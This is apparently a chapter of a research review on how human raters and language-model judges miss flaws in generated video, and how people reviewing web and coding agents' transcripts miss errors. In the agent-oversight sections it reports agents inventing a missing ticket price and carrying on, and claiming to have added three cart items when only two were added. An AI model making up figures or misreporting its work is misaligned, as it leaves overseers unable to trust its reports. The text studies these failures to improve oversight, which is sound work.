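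The best way to turn a continuous rating into a single score depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to predict how viewers will remember a video has good reason to copy their recency effect by giving later moments more weight. When the goal is to find flaws, that weighting would bring back the bias that continuous rating removed. The lowest point on the curve is then more useful, although a viewer who nudges the slider by accident can distort it more easily.

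### What annotators marked in GeneVA

Annotators can stop the video and mark what is wrong with it instead of moving a slider. Kang and colleagues used this approach in GeneVA. They took 5,452 prompts written by users of a video generator and collected one video per prompt from each of three models: Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter2. The videos total 52,326 seconds, or about 14.5 hours.

The annotators were paid workers on Prolific. Each began with a three-minute tutorial and had to play every video all the way through before marking anything. They could then jump to any frame. For each artifact they chose one of five categories:

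- shape, form or geometry
- motion
- physics
- visual artifacts
- other

Raters described the artifact in their own words and could draw a box around it. If they drew boxes on a first and last frame, the software added boxes to the frames in between. Finally, they rated the video's visual quality and its match to the prompt, each on a seven-point scale.

Annotators marked 16,451 artifacts, about one per video. They described both still and moving defects, and Kang and colleagues call unnatural movement a common problem across generators.

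| Model | Average visual quality (1 to 7) | Average artifacts marked per video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 5.4 | 0.87 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 4.4 | 1.06 |
| Pika | 4.2 | 1.09 |

Sora's videos scored at least one point higher than the others, but annotators marked only about a fifth fewer artifacts in them. The number of artifacts therefore explains little of the difference in quality.

Kang and colleagues also compared each video's quality rating with its *coverage*, the share of the video's frames and pixels that fell inside at least one box. Higher-rated videos tended to have less coverage, but the correlation was only −0.26, so coverage accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings. For Sora, the correlation was −0.13, and coverage accounts for less than 2%.

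This is roughly what duration neglect would predict. If raters judge a video by its worst moment, how much of the video is flawed should have little effect on the score. But there are other good explanations. A sixth finger covers few pixels but may bother people more than a large patch of warped background. Only one person annotated each video, so the scores mix strict raters with lenient ones. Annotators didn't have to draw boxes, and the limit of five artifacts may have hidden some of the flaws in the worst videos. The clearest test of duration neglect would keep the flaw the same and change only how long it lasts, as Hands and Avons did for television.

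One kind of fault may also affect how people rate another. Sora videos that annotators said did not match their prompts received an average visual quality rating of 5.0, compared with 5.5 for videos that did match. Annotators also marked more artifacts in the mismatched videos, an average of 1.48 compared with 0.81. Difficult prompts may produce worse videos in every respect. Alternatively, annotators who had already found one problem may have become harsher or looked more closely. The data can't separate these explanations.

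### When and where a video looks fake

GeneVA's annotators marked the flaws that stood out to them. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a more exacting task in *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*. For their dataset, DeeptraceReward, expert annotators went through 3,318 generated videos frame by frame and marked whatever made each one look fake. They drew a box around each of these *traces*, recorded when it began and ended, and wrote an explanation for 62.7% of them.

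The annotators marked 4,334 traces, about 1.3 per video. Fu and colleagues grouped the most common reasons into nine categories, which cover about 90% of the traces that annotators categorised in detail:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Object distortion | A kettle seems to melt |
| Sudden blurring | A face loses definition in mid-conversation |
| Unnatural trajectory | A ball curves sharply in mid-air |
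| Redundant object | A third arm appears during a gesture |
| Merging | Two otters blend into one shape |
| Splitting | A goalkeeper's body divides in two |
| Background distortion | A parked car stretches as someone walks past |
| Disappearance | A football vanishes in mid-kick |
| Unexpected movement | A beer glass slides by itself |

A viewer could spot the third arm in a still image, but would have to compare frames to notice the curving ball, the vanishing football and the sliding glass.

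On average, a trace lasted 4.0 seconds and a video 5.7, so the typical trace took up most of the clip. This suggests that flaws lasting a fraction of a second, such as the six-fingered hand in the earlier example, may be less common than objects that go wrong and stay wrong. However, many traces could still be brief despite this average. The share was also smaller in longer videos. Sora's traces averaged 7.3 seconds in videos averaging 16.3, although annotators marked only 38 traces in Sora's videos.

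The choice of videos also affects these figures. Fu and colleagues left out clips with severe defects throughout and clips without movement, in which people sometimes can't find anything fake. They used models such as Kling 1.0 and Pika 1.5, which are several generations old. Newer models may leave fewer or briefer flaws.

Even experts working frame by frame could not tell whether AI had made 6.0% of the videos. They sometimes disagreed about the type of trace, for instance whether an object had merged with another or disappeared, and settled such cases by majority vote. One or two further annotators then reviewed each video. This is a good way to catch mistaken marks but less certain to catch missing ones, because a reviewer has to search the clip again to find a flaw the first annotator overlooked.

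Fu and colleagues added real videos to the dataset for training models, but the annotators did not mark them. The dataset therefore can't show the annotators' false-alarm rate. That rate matters because motion blur, odd reflections and objects passing behind one another in real video could look suspicious to someone searching for flaws.

### Flaws that viewers overlook at normal speed

Researchers could find out which flaws people overlook at normal speed by having one group watch a set of clips that way and comparing their answers with a frame-by-frame inspection of the same clips. GeneVA and DeeptraceReward each provide only one side of that comparison, and they cover different videos. GeneVA's annotators could also move back and forth through a clip before answering, so their marks don't show what someone would notice in a single viewing.

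Studies in which people judge whether a video is real give a rough idea of how often they miss the signs that it was generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers labelled 1,812 real and 16,038 generated videos as real, generated or uncertain, with three reviewers per video.

| | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
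| Real videos | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Generated videos | 33.9% | 5.8% | 60.3% |

If calling a video generated counts as a flag, recall was 60.3% and the false-alarm rate was 22.8%, for a d′ of about 1.0. The reviewers did much better than chance but still accepted a third of the generated videos as real. Results varied substantially between generators. These figures don't measure missed flaws directly, because some generated videos may have had no visible flaw, and a reviewer could notice a flaw but attribute it to a bad camera.

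The 34% of judgements that accepted a generated video as real and the 6% of videos that left DeeptraceReward's annotators undecided are not directly comparable. The annotators saw output from older generators, and Fu and colleagues had already removed the still clips, which are the hardest to judge. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that frame-by-frame inspection solves most of the problem.

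People seem to use changes over time when they judge video. In *FakeParts* (2025), each participant judged 20 videos in no more than ten minutes and explained their answers. Their explanations relied heavily on simple visual cues and on whether the video was coherent across space and time. Explanations like these show only the flaws that people noticed and can put into words.

Replaying a clip should help, since a viewer can look at a different part of the picture each time. Some rating methods allow this. In SAMVIQ, another method in ITU's standard, viewers must play a sequence to the end once, and can then replay it and change their score as often as they like. In *ExDDV* (2025), a dataset of manipulated face videos, the two annotators labelled a fake video as easy if they could find more than one artifact in one play. This implies that other videos need more than one play, but it does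 not measure how many more flaws a second or third play reveals.

Slow motion should help with some flaws and may make others harder to see. At quarter speed, a sixth finger that appears for five frames stays on screen for about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2. But a face that gradually changes into someone else's over 30 seconds would take two minutes to change, and speeding the clip up would probably work better. Slow motion also makes it harder to judge whether an object falls at a natural speed. A rater with time for two viewings might therefore do best to watch once at normal speed and once in slow motion, though none of these studies tested that combination.

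Training is common in annotation projects, but its effect is just as unclear. For *GenVideoLens* (2026), seven graduate students with backgrounds in AI and computer vision learned to judge videos on 15 separate dimensions. They practised on examples in which one dimension was right and another wrong, such as a scene with consistent lighting but an incorrect reflection. All seven were trained, and every GeneVA annotator watched the tutorial, so neither project had an untrained group for comparison. Some instruction seems necessary, because participants in Kang and colleagues' pilot experiments often disagreed about what counted as an artifact. Clear definitions can resolve that disagreement, but they may not help anyone spot a flaw that lasts only a fifth of a second.

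## Why automated judges miss temporal artifacts in video

Most automated judges of video are multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text. They can rate thousands of clips without tiring, but they often receive only a fraction of a clip's frames, and they can miss a flaw that a person would easily spot in the frames they do receive.

### How a judge turns video into a verdict

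A typical judge first selects some of the video's frames, usually at equal intervals, and drops the rest. An image encoder then converts each selected frame into tokens that represent small patches of the picture. Finally, a language model reads the tokens together with a question, such as whether the video contains any artifacts, and writes an answer or a score.

The first two steps lose information because a model can read only a limited number of tokens. *Verus-Insight*, which presents a detector for generated video, limited its training clips to 64 frames of at most 65,536 pixels each, equal to a 256-by-256 square. A full high-definition frame has about 32 times as many pixels, so shrinking it to fit would reduce a finger 20 pixels wide to less than 4 pixels. In *Artifact-Bench*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) suggest that models also lose small defects when they compress a frame's tokens.

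In the last step, the model has to connect the frames to each other. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan et al., 2025) argues that most video models are badly designed for this because they first identify what is in each frame and only then look for connections over time.

### Flaws that fall between the sampled frames

Suppose a flaw is visible for d seconds and the software takes one frame every D seconds. If d is at least as long as D, some frame always lands on the flaw. If d is shorter, a frame lands on it only when the flaw begins less than d seconds before the next sample. Since the flaw could begin at any point in the interval between samples, the chance of that is d/D:

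P(flaw appears in at least one frame) = min(1, d/D)

The table applies this to a sixth finger that is visible for 0.2 seconds.

| Sampling | Seconds between frames | Chance that a frame shows the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second | 1 | 20% |
| 4 frames per second | 0.25 | 80% |
| 8 frames per second | 0.125 | 100% |
| 8 frames from a 5-second clip | 0.625 | 32% |
| 64 frames from a 2-minute clip | 1.875 | 11% |

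An automated judge needs at least two frames to detect movement, whereas a static flaw such as a sixth finger can be visible in one. At 8 frames per second, a 0.2-second event appears in two frames only 60% of the time.

Detecting a relational flaw also requires frames from both sides of the change. Suppose the red mug is on screen for half a second before the camera turns to the window, and the blue one for half a second after it turns back. At one frame per second, the judge has a 50% chance of receiving a frame that shows the red mug and the same chance for the blue one, but its chance of receiving both averages only 25%. Because the samples are evenly spaced, the exact chance of receiving both ranges from 0% to 50%, depending on how long the camera is turned away.

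Regular sampling can even hide a flaw that lasts for the whole clip. If a wall in a 24-frame-per-second video alternates between two shades with every frame, a judge that receives 12 frames per second gets every second frame, so the wall always has the same shade. At 8 frames per second, it gets every third frame, and the flicker is visible.

### Giving the judge more frames

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as which way an object moved after an impact. Half of the timed events lasted 0.54 seconds or less. Only 79 of the videos were AI-generated, so the results mostly show whether models notice brief events, not whether they recognise defects.

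The best model in the main test, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84% correctly on a sample of 200 questions. Most models received one frame per second, and Liu and colleagues then reran many of them at eight frames per second.

| Model | Correct at 1 frame per second | Correct at 8 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 37.0% |
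| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 15.6% | 13.8% |

Frame limits complicate the comparison. Models that received separate images got at most 64 per video at the lower rate and 128 at the higher one, except GPT-5.4, which never got more than 50. With a limit of 128, a model gets the full 8 frames per second only for videos of up to 16 seconds, and gets about 2 frames per second for a one-minute video. Roughly three quarters of the videos were short enough to avoid this problem. On videos so short that neither limit applied, GPT-5.4 improved by 14.7 percentage points and Qwen3.5-27B by only 0.5.

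More frames therefore help some models a lot but leave most of the errors in place. To find out why, two annotators examined the frames that five of the models had received for 300 of the questions. The frames clearly showed 42% to 44% of the events needed for an answer at one frame per second, and 90% to 97% at 8 frames per second. For four open-weight models, the annotators judged the frames at the higher rate sufficient to answer at least 278 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

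Models seem to have trouble partly because they can't reliably find the right moment. Liu and colleagues asked three models to give the start and end times of the events that supported their answers. Even with lenient matching, the models located every necessary event in at most 10% of questions, although about 97% of the events had at least one frame. Accuracy also fell as videos got longer. Seed-2.0-Pro answered more than 41% of questions correctly for videos under 20 seconds but only one of 21 for videos over three minutes. The sample of long videos is small, and they may have been harder in other ways, but the pattern suggests that these models may be unreliable for checking long clips.

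### Whether judges use the order of frames

To catch a flaw such as the ball that curves in mid-air, a judge has to use the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames is one way to test whether a model does this. If its answers are just as good afterwards, it was probably not using the order.

*GenVideoLens* tested two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on judging whether clips were consistent from frame to frame, whether faces and bodies moved continuously, and whether objects interacted in physically plausible ways. It used F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Shuffling the frames changed none of the six scores by more than 0.02. Supplying every frame instead of eight raised two scores and lowered the other four.

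*GenVideoLens* concludes that such models mostly analyse individual frames. This is plausible, but five of the six scores were already below 0.3 with eight frames in the correct order, so shuffling could not lower them much. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with different questions and mostly larger models, and found that order did matter. Shuffling reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 27.3% to 19.4% and roughly halved its accuracy on counting questions. Two other models lost 5.2 and 2.4 points. None of the three got worse at judging whether an event had happened, which often takes only one good frame.

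Upadhyay and colleagues created a much more extreme test, SpookyBench, in which single frames are useless. Each of its 451 videos shows black and white speckles. In most of them, the speckles inside a hidden word or shape move one way while those outside it move the opposite way, so a viewer can see the word or shape only while the video plays. Six people identified 98% of the hidden content, while every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero.

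Sparse sampling does not fully explain that result, because the four models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested at different frame rates still scored zero at 30 frames per second, when people scored 96%. Sampling at one frame per second could produce the result on its own, since people also scored zero at that rate and only 59% at 10. Training two models on 400 of the videos did not help. Performance improved when conventional software detected the motion and drew its boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o then identified 59% of the content, though it still failed on nearly all the videos made from moving scenes.

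This suggests that a judge could do better if other software made motion visible in a still image. However, *GenVideoLens* gave its two small models similar motion maps, and they were still right only about half the time about whether events were physically possible. In SpookyBench, the outline of the moving region is the answer, whereas a judge of generated video also has to determine whether the motion makes sense.

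SpookyBench shows that a model can do well on ordinary video questions while being unable to see anything through motion alone. The zero scores it reports are from 2025, and current models may score differently. Its videos also differ from most generated video, in which a flawed motion usually leaves some trace in individual frames.

### Recognising artifacts

Tang and colleagues tested 19 models directly on the artifacts in generated video. They first examined many generated clips and sorted what was wrong into 30 types of artifact, which they grouped under three headings:

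- **Surface artifacts** are defects in colour, exposure, texture or image quality that a viewer can identify mainly from how part of the picture looks.
- **Structural defects** are errors in how objects and scenes fit together, such as distorted bodies or objects that change identity.
- **Temporal-semantic violations** are errors in motion, cause and effect, common sense or continuity, which often require comparing frames.

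The benchmark has 1,100 questions in three tasks. In the first, the model says whether a video is real or generated. In the second, it picks the more realistic of two generated videos with similar content. In the third, it has to identify exactly which of six types of artifact are present in a generated video. Experts sorted the questions for each task into three levels of difficulty, and four human experts also took the test. All the models received 5 frames per second by default, enough for a flaw lasting 0.2 seconds to appear in at least one frame.

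The table compares the human experts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall score of the 19 models.

| Task | Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or generated | Human experts | 95.6% | 92.6% | 90.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| More realistic of two | Human experts | 88.0% | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| Which artifacts are present | Human experts | 82.9% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
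| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 6.4% | 3.8% |

The second task is the most worrying for developers, because reward models and rankings depend on this kind of choice. No model did reliably better than chance. The best average was 53.1%, which is within the range guessing would produce on 250 pairs. Tang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on such judgements could learn superficial patterns instead of making more realistic videos.

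The third task has 63 possible combinations of answers, and a model gets no credit for a partly correct one. Random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 9.8% is better than chance, but human experts averaged 80.3% under the same rules.

People had more trouble with the harder levels, but many models did not. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on superficial cues. Some models may simply have given every video the same answer, which would explain why seven scored exactly 35.6% on the hardest level of the first task. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently better.

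Some newer models do better on parts of the test. *Verus-Insight* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash, from July 2026, picked the more realistic video 62% of the time, clearly better than chance, but identified the right artifacts only 12% of the time. GPT-5.5, from April, scored 53% and 11% on the same two measures. Results also vary with the test set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57% on the pairs in this evaluation and 49% in the original.

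### Temporal flaws compared with surface flaws

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference between surface and temporal artifacts with two failures. In one, a paddle passes through the side of a boat in a small part of the picture. In the other, two footballs become one and then two again, which the model can see only by following them across several frames. The paper does not report separate scores for the two kinds of artifact.

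*GenVideoLens* does provide separate scores, based on 400 generated clips of one to five seconds. Each model received eight frames per clip. The table gives F1 scores for the two strongest general-purpose models.

| What the model judged | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Edges and contours | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lighting and shadows | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Colour consistency | 0.10 | 0.10 |
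| Consistency between frames | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Movement of faces and bodies | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Physical interactions | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Temporal logic | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Both models did worse on movement, interactions and temporal logic than on texture and edges, but they did as well on consistency between frames as on texture. Their lowest scores were for colour and lighting, which a judge can often assess from a single frame. Temporal flaws were therefore not always harder for them. The models seem able to notice that something looks different from one frame to the next, but they have more trouble spotting flaws when that takes some understanding of how light, bodies and objects behave.

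The scores are not perfectly comparable, because precision, and therefore F1, tends to be lower for rarer flaws.

The number of questions in a prompt also affects a judge's answers. When the two small models judged several of these aspects in one prompt, they gave the same answer for every aspect more than 90% of the time. Another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to go through all 15 aspects before deciding whether each video was generated. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 80%, but only because it called practically every video generated, and 80% of the videos were. Anyone using a small model as a judge should therefore ask about one kind of flaw at a time and include real videos to measure false alarms.

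### Training a detector to find artifacts

*Verus-Insight* trained Qwen3-VL-8B to inspect videos more methodically. The resulting detector lists what to check in a given video, checks each item, and then decides whether the video is real. It was first trained to write these lists and to follow a marked region as it moved through a clip, and then trained on thousands of worked examples. About two thirds of the listed items in these examples were normal, so that the detector would not learn to treat every item on its list as a flaw.

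The last stage was reinforcement learning. The detector earned nothing for a wrong verdict, 0.2 points for a correct one, and up to 0.8 more for naming the artifacts that human annotators had marked, or for reporting none in a real video.

The developers tested the result on 96 real and 96 generated videos in which annotators had marked artifacts frame by frame. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of generated videos the model flags and the share of real videos it passes.

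| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Verus-Insight | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Recall of marked artifacts | 14.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Precision of reported artifacts | 5.2% | 17.1% | 25.7% | 18.5% |

Training greatly improved the detector's verdicts and more than tripled its precision, but the detector found hardly any more of the marked artifacts. It can be right about most videos while missing 85% of their artifacts, because one convincing artifact is enough to show that a video is generated. This is adequate for catching fakes, but a developer who wants to know what to fix in a generator needs a much more complete list.

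Gains were larger on videos from DeeptraceReward, where recall rose from 18% to 37% and precision from 2% to 34%. But the training data included 2,000 other videos from that dataset, so this was an easier test. Removing the tracking exercise lowered F1 for finding artifacts on the 192 videos only modestly, from 0.160 to 0.144.

*Verus-Insight* describes three detector failures that match ways human overseers fail. In one video, a plank lying on the ground stands up by itself over half a second. The detector received four frames per second, so the movement was in its input, but it checked a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn instead of the plank, and called the video fake for another reason. The other two failures came from VideoVeritas, an earlier detector. It examined a potter's fingers merging with wet clay and judged the movement natural. It also identified some text as gibberish,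 but attributed this to later editing and called the video real.

### Measuring motion without a language model

Other software measures motion directly. *DynamicEval* (Babu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such metrics for videos in which the camera moves. They are meant to improve on VBench, an existing set of automatic metrics, two of which compare general descriptions of whole frames. Those descriptions can stay almost the same when a small part of the background warps.

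The first new metric checks the background. It predicts each frame from the frames on either side, using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves. Large differences between the predicted and actual frames suggest a distortion. A moving camera also causes large differences around the edges of objects, where background appears or disappears from view, so Babu and colleagues exclude those edges along with the moving objects.

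The second metric tracks many points on each object and measures the distances between neighbouring points. These distances should change smoothly when an object or the camera moves, so sudden irregular changes suggest that the object is deforming.

To test the metrics, Babu and colleagues collected human choices between pairs of videos from ten generators. They averaged each metric's score with the corresponding VBench score.

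| | VBench | With the new metric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices, background | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Agreement with human choices, objects | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Correlation with human ranking of generators, background | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with human ranking of generators, objects | 0.33 | 0.77 |

For individual pairs, the improvement is only about two percentage points, and the result is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs where all three annotators gave the same answer, agreement with them rose to 62.7% for both background and objects. The metrics are much better at ranking generators, because averaging over hundreds of videos cancels many of their errors. With only ten generators, though, the correlations are imprecise. A company could reasonably use these metrics to help compare generators, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two clips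 or rewarding a single one.

Babu and colleagues acknowledge that software for estimating flow and tracking points can make errors on generated video. They argue that these errors are partly useful, because distorted videos tend to cause larger ones and so get worse scores.

How the metrics work also determines which flaws they can catch. The background metric is well suited to catching a wall that flickers with every frame, because the frames on either side predict the wrong shade for the middle one. But it averages errors over the whole clip, so a distortion lasting 0.2 seconds affects only 2% of a ten-second video's score. The object metric detects sudden changes, so a face that turns into someone else's over 30 seconds could pass as smooth motion. Neither metric is likely to catch the mug that changes colour while the camera is on the window, because the background metric compares neighbouring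 frames and the object metric measures only the positions of points.

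## What people miss when they read agent transcripts

A person reviewing an agent's run usually has the whole transcript, whereas an automated judge may never receive the frame that contains a flaw. The person can still skip the step that matters, or read it and see nothing wrong. The few experiments that have measured how often this happens are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

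### An invented ticket price

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface to an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists the agent's plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, with screenshots alongside. The agent finishes by writing an answer.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. The table excludes the attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

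| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task required prices for two adults and two young children over four visits. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and carried on. This is a buried flaw, a single made-up figure in an otherwise ordinary calculation. Three of the six participants noticed it, but none of them reached the right answer.

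Other problems were even easier to overlook. Three participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. One of them noticed because Magentic-UI asked about it, and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Ten wrong results out of 12 is not a miss rate, because some participants saw a problem and could not get the agent to fix it, and others saw one and let it go. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

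### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants in the first study had found the transcripts long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising them:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, joined by arrows.
- **Citations:** a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

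The researchers wrote the summaries by hand. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and said either whether each answer was correct or that they had too little information to tell. Each type of summary came with three tasks, two of which had wrong answers. Participants could always read the full transcript.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
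|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column represents 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the specification's large lead over the flowchart comes from a small sample. Each summary also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring was uneven too, because "Too little information" counted as a correct verdict on both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but on only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. These results are a good reason to test specifications further, but they don't establish that specifications work better.

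### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. Half of the participants gave a reason like this, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

An agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is good. To answer the aquarium question, an agent should look up the ticket and pass prices, multiply and subtract. A flowchart of those steps could look the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Someone who checks only that each step belongs in the plan will approve both versions.

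Judging the process does catch some errors. In a task about hikes that parents had recommended, one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A reader can spot a skipped step because it leaves a gap in the process, which a made-up price does not.

Evidence can reassure people in the same way. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer partly by saying that the summary contained supporting evidence, and others did not open all the screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people treated fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

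Relational flaws are hard to catch because the reader has to remember an instruction while searching for the step that broke it. A specification may make this easier by putting each requirement next to the evidence for it. But several participants found the specification confusing because it was so detached from what the agent had done. Participants turned to the full transcript eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some of the specification's apparent advantage could come from that extra reading.

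### Faster checking without fewer misses

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant part of the transcript and the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI layout. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface, so this comparison is fairer than the previous one.

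| | Ordinary layout | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each interface. Accuracy was slightly lower with the ordinary layout because participants rejected two right answers when using it.

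Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among participants who missed an error is more worrying, because someone who is sure of a wrong verdict has little reason to look again. However, that estimate is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its confidence interval ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

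The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly reported that a requirement had been met, participants saw the mistake a second time with a tick that suggested approval.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces, since anyone who looks up the answer needs the transcript less. It probably also raised accuracy with both interfaces. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so catching 13 errors out of 24 may be better than ordinary users would manage.

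Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern in 96 runs by web agents. They marked the steps that someone would need to see to check the answer, and only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run qualified. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's filters and searches still in place.

Fourteen people then used HANSEL for half of their tasks and an ordinary list of source links for the other half. They submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The correct trials took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Both groups of researchers made checking quicker, but neither clearly showed that people caught more errors.

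An incomplete search is hard to find with any tool that organises what the agent did. If the agent never visited the page with the right answer, the tool can't highlight that page because it isn't in the transcript. Every participant in the third Microsoft study complained that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough in at least one run. One pointed out that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

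### Confidence and lapses over a session

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check an agent's work over several tasks in a row. They had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a *visible failure*, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect* that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

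One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one task that had no usable result. The table shows the main route to a fix.

| What participants did | Silent defects |
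|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by other means, one by reading and editing the code directly. Most failures therefore happened early. Participants nearly always did some checking, but in about half of the cases they never produced any evidence of the defect. In another five cases they had the evidence but misread it.

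Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they fixed.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings did not work for comparing people, because someone who always rates their own work as thorough is not necessarily more careful than someone who doesn't. But a manager could use the ratings to notice when a reviewer is checking less carefully than usual.

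Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing and retesting the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo this.

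That explanation fits the first number better than the second. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects overall, counting those both before and after the visible failure. If extra care simply wore off, the rate should have dropped back to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. That figure is based on 11 defects from only six people. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance could still account for much of it.

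Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but they fixed another defect only once in 12. In that defect, the code merged gym classes that should have stayed separate when one ended exactly as the next began. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. It also comes from a session in which a third of the tasks had a silent defect, and when flaws are rarer, people tend to miss a larger share of them.

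Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28% in the first. Between the two halves, they saw how their first solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks afterwards, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they were better at recognising it. Practice and feedback could both have helped, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

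Each of these defects was in a single short function, so participants could see all the relevant code at once and did not have to connect an instruction at step 12 with an email at step 160. The study is good evidence that people's checking lapses over a session, even when there is little to read, but it does not estimate how much they would miss in a long transcript.

### Reading only the summary

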